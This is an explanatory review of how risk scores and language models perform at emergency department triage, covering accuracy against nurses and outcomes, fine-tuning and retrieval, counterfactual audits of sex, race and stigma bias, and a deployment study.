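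Two hypothetical scores, A and B, both have an AUC of 0.875. Score A ranks three quarters of the critically ill patients above everyone else and the remaining quarter at random among the well patients. Score B ranks three quarters of the well patients below everyone else and the remaining quarter at random among the critically ill. The table shows how many critically ill patients each score would find, depending on how many false alarms the hospital accepts.

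| Well patients flagged | Critically ill found by A | Critically ill found by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0% |
| 10% | 78% | 40% |
| 25% | 81% | 100% |

A hospital with hardly any spare beds should choose A, and one that can tolerate many false alarms should choose B, but comparing their AUCs wouldn't show this.

The AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are correct, a property called calibration. Halving every predicted risk would not change the order of the patients, so the AUC would stay the same. But a hospital that assigned everyone with a risk above 10 percent to level 2 would then miss the patients whose original predicted risk was between 10 and 20 percent. Ashour and El-Banna found that studies often reported calibration poorly and rarely tested a model outside the hospital where it was developed.

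They also modelled AI-assisted triage and estimated that, per 10,000 visits, it could miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, that is three or four extra false alarms for each additional critically ill patient found.

This would be a very good trade-off. For every 10,000 visits in the Californian data, nurses put roughly 100 patients who needed a critical intervention below level 2, and about 1,600 who didn't need one at level 1 or 2. Another 120 false alarms would be a small increase. However, the modelled figures depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the hospital sets its cut-off, and nobody has observed them in a real department.

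### Seven language models in Thessaloniki

Language models read a description of the patient and name a triage level, without using a fitted cut-off. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, ran one of the largest tests, using 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Greece where 25 emergency doctors, not nurses, had done the triage. They turned the records into short English descriptions with the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. They then gave seven models the same prompt, which asked for an ESI level, a referral clinic and a prediction of whether the patient needed admission.

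| Model | Exact agreement with doctor | Quadratic kappa | Levels too urgent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.18 | 0.15 |

(The study's abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 a higher kappa, about the same as DeepSeek's, but its detailed results don't support that.)

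All seven models overtriaged on average, but a model can do that and still undertriage many patients. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average error, yet it predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly predicted admission for about 75 percent of the admitted patients and discharge for 76 percent of those who went home. Qwen's figures were 79 percent and only 57 percent.

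GPT-5 Instant's results are suspiciously bad. Its accuracy was close to chance on triage level and admission, and poor on choice of clinic. The prompt referred to "patients" and requested spreadsheet-ready output, so the researchers may have submitted many patients at once. If they did, and the model skipped one, every later answer would have been matched to the wrong patient. This is only a guess, but it would be unwise to conclude from this test that GPT-5 is much worse at triage than its competitors.

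Nedos and colleagues also left out answers in the wrong format, such as those naming clinics that don't exist. The share of patients removed ranged from 2.1 percent for GPT-5 Thinking to 9.6 percent for DeepSeek, the model with the best agreement. In a working department, those patients would have no triage level until someone noticed.

The models were much better at identifying the affected part of the body than the urgency of the problem. The study measured choice of clinic by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the patients who belong in a category and rarely puts others there. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 for ophthalmology but 0.19 for the shock room, where the sickest patients go, and 0.24 for the fast track for minor problems. Missing vital signs may explain some of this, although the doctors had mostly skipped them for patients who were clearly not very ill.

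### Better instructions and retrieved cases

In a study at a German university hospital, the prompt seemed to matter more than the choice of model. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared models with nurses on 16,107 consecutive adult walk-in patients between October 2023 and February 2024. Agreement, measured by quadratic kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only a prompt that led the model through the triage algorithm step by step reached the top of that range. This fits the telephone triage test by Janiszewski and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 improved greatly once it had to answer a guideline's questions one at a time.

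Most of the models were also overconfident. Across models, the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement with the nurse ranged from 10 to 36 percentage points. The models were poor at deciding whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or in the urgent care practice next to it, with a kappa of 0.30 at best. A pre-arrival adviser has to make much the same decision with less information.

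The Hong Kong system in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* uses DeepSeek-V3 to summarize the nurse's note, pick up to two relevant sections of the Hong Kong triage guideline, and find similar patients among 3,000 other visits to the same hospital. The model then makes one recommendation from the formal definitions of the triage levels, one from the guideline and one from the similar cases, and reconciles them. The system takes about a minute per patient.

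The researchers tested the system on 236 visits. Two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience set the reference level without seeing the level originally assigned, and a third settled their disagreements. DeepSeek-V3 without retrieval matched the reference level for 54.2 percent of visits, and the full system matched it for 80.2 percent. Quadratic kappa rose from 0.80 to 0.90, about the same as the agreement between the two nurses (0.89). Most of the gain came from less overtriage. When the researchers grouped the levels into immediate, urgent and nonurgent, overtriage fell from 28.8 to 12.7 percent, while undertriage changed little, from 1.7 to 1.3 percent.

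A retrieved guideline doesn't always help. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave the ESI handbook to two models that were triaging children. GPT-4o's disagreement with the nurses fell from 57 to 48 percent. Disagreement rose from 26 to 66 percent for a small model that they had already trained on the hospital's records, because it overtriaged far more children.

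### Models trained on a hospital's own records

That small model was made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on local examples. Hospitals like the idea partly because a small model can run on their own machines, so no patient data leave the hospital.

In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) fine-tuned eight small open models on US emergency records. The best model chose the same triage level as the nurse for 66.0 percent of the test patients, compared with 62.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not fine-tuned on these records. The difference is 14 of about 420 patients, which could easily be due to chance. The fine-tuned models could also have learned that 91 percent of the patients in this data set were level 2 or 3. All the models read a history taken from the discharge note, which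 doctors wrote after triage, so the scores probably overstate how accurate the models would be at triage.

Aljohani and colleagues found a much larger gain from fine-tuning. Their fine-tuned model disagreed with the nurses on 25.9 percent of 353 children, compared with 57.0 percent for GPT-4o. But it undertriaged more children (13.4 percent compared with 7.4 percent). It made the most worrying error, giving a level 2 child a less urgent level, in 6.3 percent of all its answers, compared with 2.3 percent of GPT-4o's. Training on the nurses' levels made the model about as cautious as the nurses, which improved agreement but made it somewhat less safe. The children in this test had unusually complete records, and none were at level 1.

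The same study also tested the models without vital signs, a version of the deletion test proposed earlier for crowded nights. The fine-tuned model's disagreement rose only from 25.9 to 29.8 percent. GPT-4o's disagreement fell from 57.0 to 48.4 percent because it overtriaged fewer children, but its level 2 errors rose from 2.3 to 8.3 percent of all answers. Judged by agreement alone, GPT-4o would appear to do better without vital signs.

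A language model may not be the right tool when a hospital has plenty of structured data. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned Qwen model with XGBoost on 14,832 visits to a Korean children's emergency department. XGBoost had only the structured fields, while the language model also read the nurse's free text. The first column of results shows the score for assigning level 3 to every child.

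| | Always level 3 | Fine-tuned language model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with nurse | 45.0% | 58.6% | 69.4% |
| Within one level | 93.0% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Undertriage | 11.3% | 14.8% | 16.1% |
| Overtriage | 43.7% | 26.6% | 14.5% |
| Level 1 children recognized | 0% | 38.2% | 52.2% |
| Level 2 children recognized | 0% | 28.1% | 62.2% |
| Level 5 children recognized | 0% | 3.7% | 56.7% |

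Suppliers and researchers often quote the share of answers "within one level", but the first column shows that this figure means little. XGBoost was clearly more accurate than the language model here. An untuned version had done no better than guessing on the US records in the crowding section, but this time XGBoost had far more visits to learn from and the researchers tuned it properly. The language model made fewer large errors. It gave level 4 or 5 to 6.6 percent of the level 2 children, compared with 9.8 percent for XGBoost, probably because the language model's training penalized that mistake heavily.

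*Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026) reports by far the highest accuracy for a locally trained model. In Lille, the model had 90.0 percent exact agreement with a consensus of senior doctors, compared with 30.3 percent for the triage nurses, but I would not trust either figure.

The model, which combines a French language model with XGBoost, was trained on 526 patients. It triaged all of them correctly, but only about half of the other 131. That is 90 percent of all 657 patients, so the reported accuracy seems to include the training patients. The sensitivity for levels 1 and 2 was also calculated on all 90 such patients, most of whom were in the training set. Lansiaux acknowledges severe overfitting, and about 50 percent is the better estimate of accuracy on new patients.

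The nurses' figure has a different problem, which is that the article contradicts itself on how many patients nurses and doctors rated more than one level apart. It gives 47 in one place, but its results table implies about 330. The patients were also hardly typical, since fewer than ten volunteer nurses recorded their conversations and the study used 0.9 percent of the department's visits. Only four of those patients were level 1.

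### Where the errors fall on the scale

Language models rarely assign level 1. In the test by Young and Matthews, 16.8 percent of cases were level 1, but Gemini 3 Flash assigned that level to only 1.6 percent of cases and put 78 percent of the true level 1 cases at level 2. The test by Zhang and colleagues included 33 level 1 patients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put 30 of them at level 2 and 3 at level 3, while a fine-tuned Mistral model correctly assigned level 1 to eight.

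How serious this is depends on what the software is for. Patients who need help breathing rarely wait for someone to type a note, and Aljohani and colleagues left such children out of their study because they go straight to a treatment room. Confusing levels 1 and 2 changes little if a department treats them almost alike, but it would matter a great deal if the software decided when to call the resuscitation team.

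Confusing level 2 with level 3 is more dangerous in most departments, because a level 3 patient goes to the waiting room. Mrs. Doyle would wait there with sepsis if she were put at level 3. The published figures for the fine-tuned Korean model imply that it put at least 60 percent of the level 2 children at level 3.

For patients at the less urgent triage levels, models differ mainly in how much they overtriage, even when they come from the same company. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (2025) tested eight models on 1,057 real conversations between Korean triage nurses and patients at levels 3 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 90.9 percent of the more urgent patients but only 23.3 percent of the less urgent ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 88.9 percent of the less urgent patients, but the published figures imply that it recognized only about 68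 percent of the more urgent ones. Flash was the most accurate of the eight models, at 73.8 percent. But around 72 percent of the patients seem to have been in the more urgent group, so a program that put every patient in that group would have been nearly as accurate.

These models read complete conversations, but an agent that interviews patients has to judge a patient partway through one. Srirag and colleagues found that models do worse at that stage than on finished records.

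### Better diagnoses than doctors

The most impressive comparison with doctors tested diagnosis rather than triage levels. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the same text from 76 emergency records in Boston to two experienced doctors and OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. Two other doctors scored the diagnoses and could almost never tell which came from the model.

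With only the information available at triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1 percent of patients, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 percent for the two doctors. By admission, the figures were 81.6 percent for o1 and 78.9 and 69.7 percent for the doctors. The model's advantage was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information, which is encouraging for its use there. The preprint had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024).

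But a correct diagnosis doesn't always show how urgent a case is. A model that read Mrs. Doyle's note and answered "urinary infection" would probably score well, but she could still be a level 2 or a level 4. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency decisions often concern triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, more than the exact diagnosis. A closer test of triage is whether a doctor or model lists the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss. In a separate set of teaching cases, an earlier version of o1 listed a median of 92 percent of them, not significantly more than doctors did. The doctors in the Boston comparison also had only the text and couldn't look at the patient.

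### Scoring software against fallible nurses

Most tests on real records treat the level that staff assigned as the right answer. Judged by what happened afterward, the Californian nurses triaged 68 percent of their patients correctly. Tested against those nurses' decisions, a perfect system would have scored 68 percent because it would have agreed with them only when they were right, while a system that copied all their mistakes would have scored 100 percent.

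Agreement is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose a system agrees with these nurses, who are wrong about 32 percent of patients, in 60 percent of cases. If it agrees only where they are right and corrects all their errors, it is right about 92 percent of patients. If it repeats all their errors, those make up 32 of the 60 points of agreement, and it is right about only 28 percent. Its accuracy must lie between 28 and 92 percent, but no amount of data on agreement can show where. And if a system agreed with these nurses on more than 68 percent of patients, it would have to share some of their mistakes.

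The 68 percent ceiling would fall to about 59 percent for the nurses who triaged the ESI teaching cases and rise to about 85 percent for the Korean nurses whose records Moon and colleagues gave to experts. At the children's hospital that Aljohani and colleagues studied, doctors reviewed 100 of the test cases and agreed with the nurse on 74. The fine-tuned model also agreed with the nurses on 74 percent of the children. Matching the doctors' agreement rate doesn't make the model as good as they are, because the doctors disagreed where they thought the nurse was wrong, while a model trained to imitate nurses may disagree for worse reasons.

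Some of a model's worst apparent errors may come from faults in the patient records. The fine-tuned Korean model gave level 4 to four patients whom nurses had recorded as level 1. Three were toddlers with stable measurements who had come in with vomiting, poor feeding or a cut foot. Either the notes left out what alarmed the nurse, or somebody recorded the wrong level.

Measured accuracy can rise considerably when the labels are better. In a pilot before their main test, the Hong Kong researchers compared DeepSeek-V3 with the levels that staff had assigned in routine work. Kappa was about 0.50 without retrieval and 0.75 with it. In the main test, which compared the same model with the expert consensus, kappa was 0.80 without retrieval and 0.90 with it. Better labels account for only part of the rise, because the main test also had different patients, deliberately included more of the very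 sick, and gave the system a larger library of cases.

A low ceiling also makes progress hard to see, because whenever a better model corrects a nurse's mistake, the test counts the correction as an error. The evidence lags behind the technology in any case. The Thessaloniki test used models from 2025. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, but on 50 written cases. No large test of these models on real triage records seems to have appeared yet.

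### What changes when outcomes decide

Researchers can avoid the ceiling by checking what happened to the patients. The risk scores in the meta-analysis were judged this way, which is why they can outperform conventional triage. But outcomes also depend on treatment. If a nurse spots sepsis early and antibiotics keep the patient out of intensive care, the data will show that the patient didn't become critically ill. A risk score trained on such patients will underestimate how much danger similar patients would be in without treatment.

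The Hong Kong study is unusual in judging a language model both ways. The researchers could follow 226 of the 236 patients. They counted 130 as sicker because they had signs of life-threatening illness or needed admission or substantial treatment, such as intravenous medicine.

| | Nurses | DeepSeek-V3 alone | With guideline and similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients placed at levels 1 to 3 | 117 of 130 | 122 of 130 | 124 of 130 |
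| Other patients placed at levels 4 or 5 | 78 of 96 | 66 of 96 | 77 of 96 |

Judged by outcomes, DeepSeek-V3 alone missed fewer of the sicker patients than the nurses did, although it had matched the experts for barely half the patients. Its main weakness was overtriage. The full system found seven more of the sicker patients than the nurses did, with only one more false alarm. The published test statistic implies that it also found every sicker patient the nurses had found.

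At this hospital, level 3 patients typically wait 32 minutes and those at levels 4 and 5 wait 240 minutes. Each of the seven patients might therefore have seen a doctor about three and a half hours sooner, which could matter quite a lot. The full system found them even though judging triage by outcomes tends to favor the nurses.

The result still comes from seven patients at one hospital, and the definition of "sicker" covered more than half of everyone who came in. Only 13 patients had signs of life-threatening illness, and neither the nurses nor the software put any of them at level 4 or 5, so the study can't show which is safer for the people most at risk. The researchers also combined the errors into an index of harm that gave dangerous errors more weight. The full system scored better than the nurses (13.7 compared with 19.5 per 100 patients), but that difference could be due to chance.

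The system also had the benefit of the nurses' own work, because it read the notes they had written after questioning each patient.

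## Does a patient's identity or record label change the triage level?

Nurses' notes usually give the patient's age and sex, and some also mention frequent visits, a psychiatric history or drug use. In two large US data sets, nurses' decisions differed by race and sex even after researchers adjusted for other facts, but it is hard to tell how much of that difference was error. Software is easier to test because researchers can change only the patient's sex and compare the results. When they did this, most models' triage levels shifted very little on balance, though one model clearly rated women as less urgent. Some labels in a patient's record have larger effects.

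### Differences in nurses' decisions

*The Effects of Emergency Department Crowding on Triage and Hospital Admission Decisions*, the study of 65,065 visits, also compared patients by race and sex. Black patients had 0.70 times white patients' odds of receiving level 1 or 2 (interval 0.66 to 0.74), after adjustment for age, sex, chief complaint and crowding. If 14 percent of white patients receive one of those levels, about 10 percent of otherwise similar Black patients do. Men had 1.35 times women's odds of receiving a high-urgency level, but were also slightly more likely to receive level 4 or 5.

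In California, Sax and colleagues compared each patient's triage level with the care the patient later received. The table gives relative risks, adjusted for the hospital, vital signs, past illnesses, neighborhood and other factors. A value of 1.18 means a risk 18 percent higher than in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | white patients | 1.18 | 1.05 |
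| Hispanic patients | white patients | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Asian patients | white patients | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Women | men | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Aged 80 and over | aged 18 to 29 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Before adjustment, nurses undertriaged 4.0 percent of visits by Black patients and 3.1 percent of visits by white patients. The gap was widest between Black men and white women, with Black men at 41 percent higher risk of undertriage.

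Undertriage and overtriage were both more common among Black patients. Taking their symptoms less seriously would explain the undertriage, but it should have made overtriage less common. Nurses may have judged these patients less accurately in general, or doctors may have ordered fewer tests for them, which the Californian program would count as overtriage.

### When is a difference an error?

A group's lower average urgency can be correct, and the 65,065-visit study could adjust only roughly for how ill patients were. If Black patients in that city had less access to family doctors, more of them would bring minor problems to the emergency department, and their average urgency should be lower. Equal averages could also hide undertriage if one group arrived sicker.

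One way around this is to compare patients at the same level. If nurses underrate Black patients, Black patients at level 3 should be sicker than white patients at that level, and doctors should admit them more often. At that hospital, Black and white patients at the same level had almost the same odds of admission (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.99 to 1.08). This is some evidence against large undertriage of Black patients there, but the odds could also match if nurses underrated Black patients and doctors were less willing to admit them. Men had 1.22 times women's odds of admission at the same level, so either nurses underrated men or doctors admitted them more readily.

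The Californian finding that nurses undertriage women less than men has a similar weakness. Young and Matthews cite a registry of almost 600,000 heart attack admissions in which women received less aggressive tests and treatment than men of the same race. If a doctor undertreats a woman's heart attack, she may never have the critical intervention that would have shown that the nurse undertriaged her. The result for older patients may also depend on how the correct level is defined. People over 80 usually need several tests, so level 3 will often count as correct for them, even though Nguyen found that their triage levels understated their risk of death or intensive care.

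Matching patients with similar conditions gets closer to an answer. Young and Matthews cite a matched-case study in which Black patients received less urgent levels than white patients and waited longer. But researchers can match patients only on recorded information. The best design is an experiment that randomly assigns nurses to triage different versions of written cases, identical except for the patient's race. The closest study that Young and Matthews cite tested white medical students and residents, not triage nurses. Those who held false beliefs about biological differences between races rated Black patients' pain lower and chose less accurate treatment.

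### Swapping the patient's sex

With software, researchers can show both versions to the same "nurse". In a counterfactual audit, they hold the clinical facts fixed, change one attribute and compare the levels. A model would read Mrs. Doyle's note once about a 58-year-old woman and once about a 58-year-old man. Over many such pairs, two numbers matter. One is the share of pairs in which the level changed. The other is the balance between the two directions:

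net shift = (share of pairs with the woman less urgent) − (share of pairs with the man less urgent)

A change isn't always a mistake. Abdominal pain in a young woman could mean an ectopic pregnancy, a risk that no man has.

Young and Matthews swapped the sex and first name in 9,346 cases built from Boston emergency records. They also tested the pairs with name, age and sex removed. The net shifts below are calculated from their published ratios, and a minus sign means men were rated less urgent than women.

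| Model | Level changed after swap | Level changed with identity removed | Net shift, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 |

The third column casts doubt on Young and Matthews' conclusion that all five models are systematically sensitive to gender, which they based on each model changing more than 5 percent of levels. With the name, age and sex removed, the two versions of a case should be the same text, so any change in level is random variation. Three of the models still changed levels about as often as they did with those details included, or more often. The researchers measured repeatability directly only for Gemini, which was unusually consistent.

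Random variation should raise and lower ratings about equally often, so the net shift is better evidence of bias. The shifts for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral were small enough to be chance. DeepSeek's was too large for that, and it disappeared when the identity details were removed. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini's ratio was almost five to one. Possible heart attacks belong at level 2 for both sexes, even though men have heart attacks at younger ages. Gemini's bias against women also grew with patients' age. Gemini slightly favored women under 45, which might partly reflect pregnancy risks, but among patients over 64 it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man.

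Telling the models to ignore demographics was an unreliable fix. It brought Gemini closer to balance, had almost no effect on DeepSeek, and made Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano change their triage levels roughly three to four times as often. Removing the identity details worked better for Gemini, whose agreement with the nurses' levels fell only from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.58. DeepSeek's fell from 0.54 to 0.45, perhaps because the researchers also removed age, which a triage system needs.

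DeepSeek would have passed a check for sex bias based on admission rates, because the rates for women and men were within 1.3 percentage points of each other at every level it assigned. A bias that moves one patient in 25 barely changes which patients are at each level, so the similar admission rates at the southeastern hospital can't rule out a modest bias among its nurses.

### A model trained to copy nurses

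Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used the same method to study nurses indirectly in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*. They trained a language model on emergency records from Bordeaux until its quadratic kappa with the nurses was 0.72, about the level of agreement between nurses. Then they swapped the patient's sex in 72,444 records that the model had not seen. The model's triage level changed in 8.4 percent of pairs, with a net shift of 1.1 percentage points against women (interval 0.9 to 1.3). On Boston records, the net shift was 2.2 points.

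In Young and Matthews's audit, only DeepSeek's bias was clearly larger than the bias in the copied Boston decisions when both are measured the same way. Young and Matthews describe the bias in their audit as substantially larger, but they compare ratios with a net shift.

The model learned from nurses' decisions, so the shift may reflect a habit of theirs. The shift appeared mainly in records from female nurses, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues take as a sign that the model picked up a real pattern. But male nurses had triaged only about a fifth of the patients, so the study could have missed a small effect in their records. The researchers say their results don't establish what nurses do at the bedside.

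Changing only the sex field altered many more levels (32 percent), as did changing only the words in the note (19 percent), but neither showed a consistent bias against women. A record that lists a man and then describes "her" pain probably disrupts the model's predictions, so an audit has to change every mention of the patient's sex. When the researchers retrained the model on Boston records with no sign of the patient's sex, the difference between its average levels for men and women disappeared, and its agreement with the nurses rose slightly.

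### Race, language, housing and the ambulance

Audits usually test other attributes by adding a line about them to the case. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added lines about race, insurance, housing and other circumstances to 352 children's cases and told the models to ignore such facts. They tested ten open models but dropped one because it gave the same level in all five repeat runs for fewer than 4 percent of cases. Among the other nine, adding a line about race or language changed between 5 and 72 percent of levels. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not reliably steadier. The steadiest was a small Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned for triage.

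Even that model's changes are weak evidence that race affected its triage levels. Adding "White" changed 4.8 percent of the levels and adding "Black" changed 4.3 percent, so the model seems to have reacted to the extra line itself. In the version without fine-tuning, both lines changed far more levels, but each produced a net shift of about 2 percentage points toward less urgency. An audit that compared only "Black" with no line would have reported a racial bias.

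Other lines did have opposite effects in the untuned model. It raised the urgency level for 17 percent of children who needed an interpreter and lowered it for 9 percent. For children described as English speakers, it raised the level in 5 percent of cases and lowered it in 14 percent. Some extra caution may be reasonable when a nurse can't easily question the family, but the model had instructions not to apply any.

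A model that ignored everything added to a case would also show low sensitivity, so Aljohani and colleagues tested added facts that should matter. The fine-tuned model raised the urgency of every child described as having a seizure on arrival and of 89 percent of those described as having new confusion.

A model can also treat racial groups differently without knowing anyone's race if it relies on proxy variables, which are facts that stand in for other facts, as an address can stand in for income. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 220 Boston records with favorable and unfavorable versions of 32 such facts. For about three quarters of these facts, the average triage level differed significantly between the two versions. The model rated patients who came by ambulance as more urgent, and white patients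 in the Boston data were more likely to come by ambulance than Black patients at the same triage level.

But ignoring whether a patient arrived by ambulance might make triage less accurate. In California, patients who arrived by ambulance had a 9 percent higher risk of undertriage and a 32 percent lower risk of overtriage, so nurses probably gave ambulance arrival too little weight. A model that gave it more weight could correct some of the nurses' errors and still favor white patients on average. A hospital would have to check outcomes separately for each group to find out which effect is larger.

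### "17 visits in the past 12 months"

Staff sometimes take frequent visitors and patients with a psychiatric history less seriously. *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (2026), by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, tested whether models do the same. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers used records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They paired patients who had seemed similarly ill on arrival and asked three open models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate. Given only clinical facts, all three models picked the patient at higher risk at rates well above chance.

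The researchers then added 18 kinds of detail to the records, for a total of 221,556 comparisons, as Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Describing the patient who later got worse as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons, and it did some harm in every model at both hospitals. Adding a psychiatric history switched the choice in up to 9.5 percent. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harm.

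Stigmatizing versions of a detail worsened triage more than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the two versions don't always state the same fact. One pair was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin today is in more immediate danger, which makes a lower priority harder to defend, but it also means the pair differs in clinical facts as well as wording. A cleaner test would compare "17 visits in the past 12 months" with "frequent flyer".

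Frequent visitors may in fact deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill. Because the researchers added the label themselves, the experiment can't show whether a model would be right to give it some weight in real records. Giving it weight clearly harms a patient who is about to get worse. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found such stigmatizing language in 42.8 to 59.1 percent of notes, depending on the type of note.

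Aljohani and colleagues found a different pattern in children. Their fine-tuned model was more likely to lower the level than raise it after a line about repeated visits, but a line saying the child had made no recent visits lowered levels even more. A psychiatric history tended to raise urgency. The patients, models and task were all different. When a model assigns levels, a psychiatric history can count as one more risk, but when it has to choose between two patients, that history may count against the credibility of one of them.

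### Why some audits find no effect of race or sex

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex on ChatGPT Health's advice. An older test, *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, added "White" or "Black" to 45 cases and also found no significant effect. Omar, Soffer and colleagues, in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. According to Aljohani and colleagues, the models' recommendations did differ by race, housing and income without medical justification. Those recommendations covered tests, treatment and mental health assessments as well as triage, so there were more places for bias to appear.

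Much of the disagreement could come from the size of the tests. The margin of error for a small net shift is roughly:

margin = 2 × √(share of levels that change / number of pairs)

If the triage level changes in 10 percent of pairs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 45 pairs, about 3 points with 480, and about 0.7 points with 9,346. The 960 answers from ChatGPT Health form 480 pairs for each attribute, but they come from only 60 cases, so the true margin is probably wider than 3 points. That test could at best have detected a bias the size of DeepSeek's, and would most likely have missed one the size of Gemini's.

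Whether a bias shows up also depends on the task. ChatGPT Health chose among four broad kinds of advice, so a bias that moves a patient from level 2 to level 3 might leave the advice at "go to the emergency department". Models also differ on the same task and prompt, as the five in the sex-swap audit did. Lee and colleagues found that preferences could depend on combinations of sex and race, which testing each attribute separately can miss.

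A hospital could hardly run such an audit on a nurse. Detecting a net shift of 2 percentage points takes about 2,000 pairs, or 4,000 written cases. At two minutes per case, a nurse would need more than three weeks of full-time work and would soon notice that every case appeared twice. A model can triage all 4,000 without remembering the first version of a case when it reads the second, and the hospital can repeat the test with its own notes.

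But swapping words in a finished note tests only the step from the note to the triage level. If a nurse asks men about chills more often than women, neither version of Mrs. Doyle's note will mention chills, and the audit will find no difference. To test an agent that interviews patients, the hospital would need simulated patients who differ only in identity and give the same answers to the same questions. It could then check whether the agent asks all of them about chills.

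## What happens when nurses and AI triage together?

Most of the tests described so far had software triage patients on its own. In practice, the software usually proposes a level and a nurse decides, so patients depend on how accurate the two are together. UMass Memorial Health, a US hospital group, has expanded its use of one such tool, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai were using another in mid-2025, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*. Very few studies have measured how such tools affect patients, and the most informative one did not include hospitals without the tool for comparison.

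### A risk score in three American departments

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, studied about 175,000 visits to three emergency departments in the northeastern United States, comparing the six months before each department started using a risk score with the six months after. The screen showed nurses a recommended ESI level and a short written explanation, then asked whether they agreed and which level they chose, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length.

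*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later economic study by some of the same researchers, explains how the tool reached its recommendation. The tool used the patient's age, sex, vital signs, complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the probabilities of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passed a threshold, it recommended level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it used the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5.

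| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 min | 292 min |

With the tool, nurses also gave an urgent level to a larger share of the patients who later needed critical care. High-urgency patients who needed such care were sent there over two hours sooner. The published percentages imply that nurses put almost the same number of patients at levels 1 and 2 in both periods, about 22,700, so they seem to have chosen those patients better rather than just become more cautious.

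The other changes are harder to credit to the tool. Visits rose by 9.6 percent, and if all the additional patients had minor problems, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have risen to about 30 percent without any change in how nurses triaged. But the number of level 3 patients fell by about 4,500 even though the departments were busier, which suggests that nurses did triage differently.

The roll-out began in May 2021 and ended in April 2023, so for the first and last departments, the months before it fell mostly in autumn and winter and the months after mostly in spring and summer. Respiratory infections fill hospitals in winter, and how long a patient waits for intensive care depends on free beds as well as on triage. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends could have affected the results. They also didn't follow patients after the emergency department, so they can't say whether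 fewer died or suffered lasting harm.

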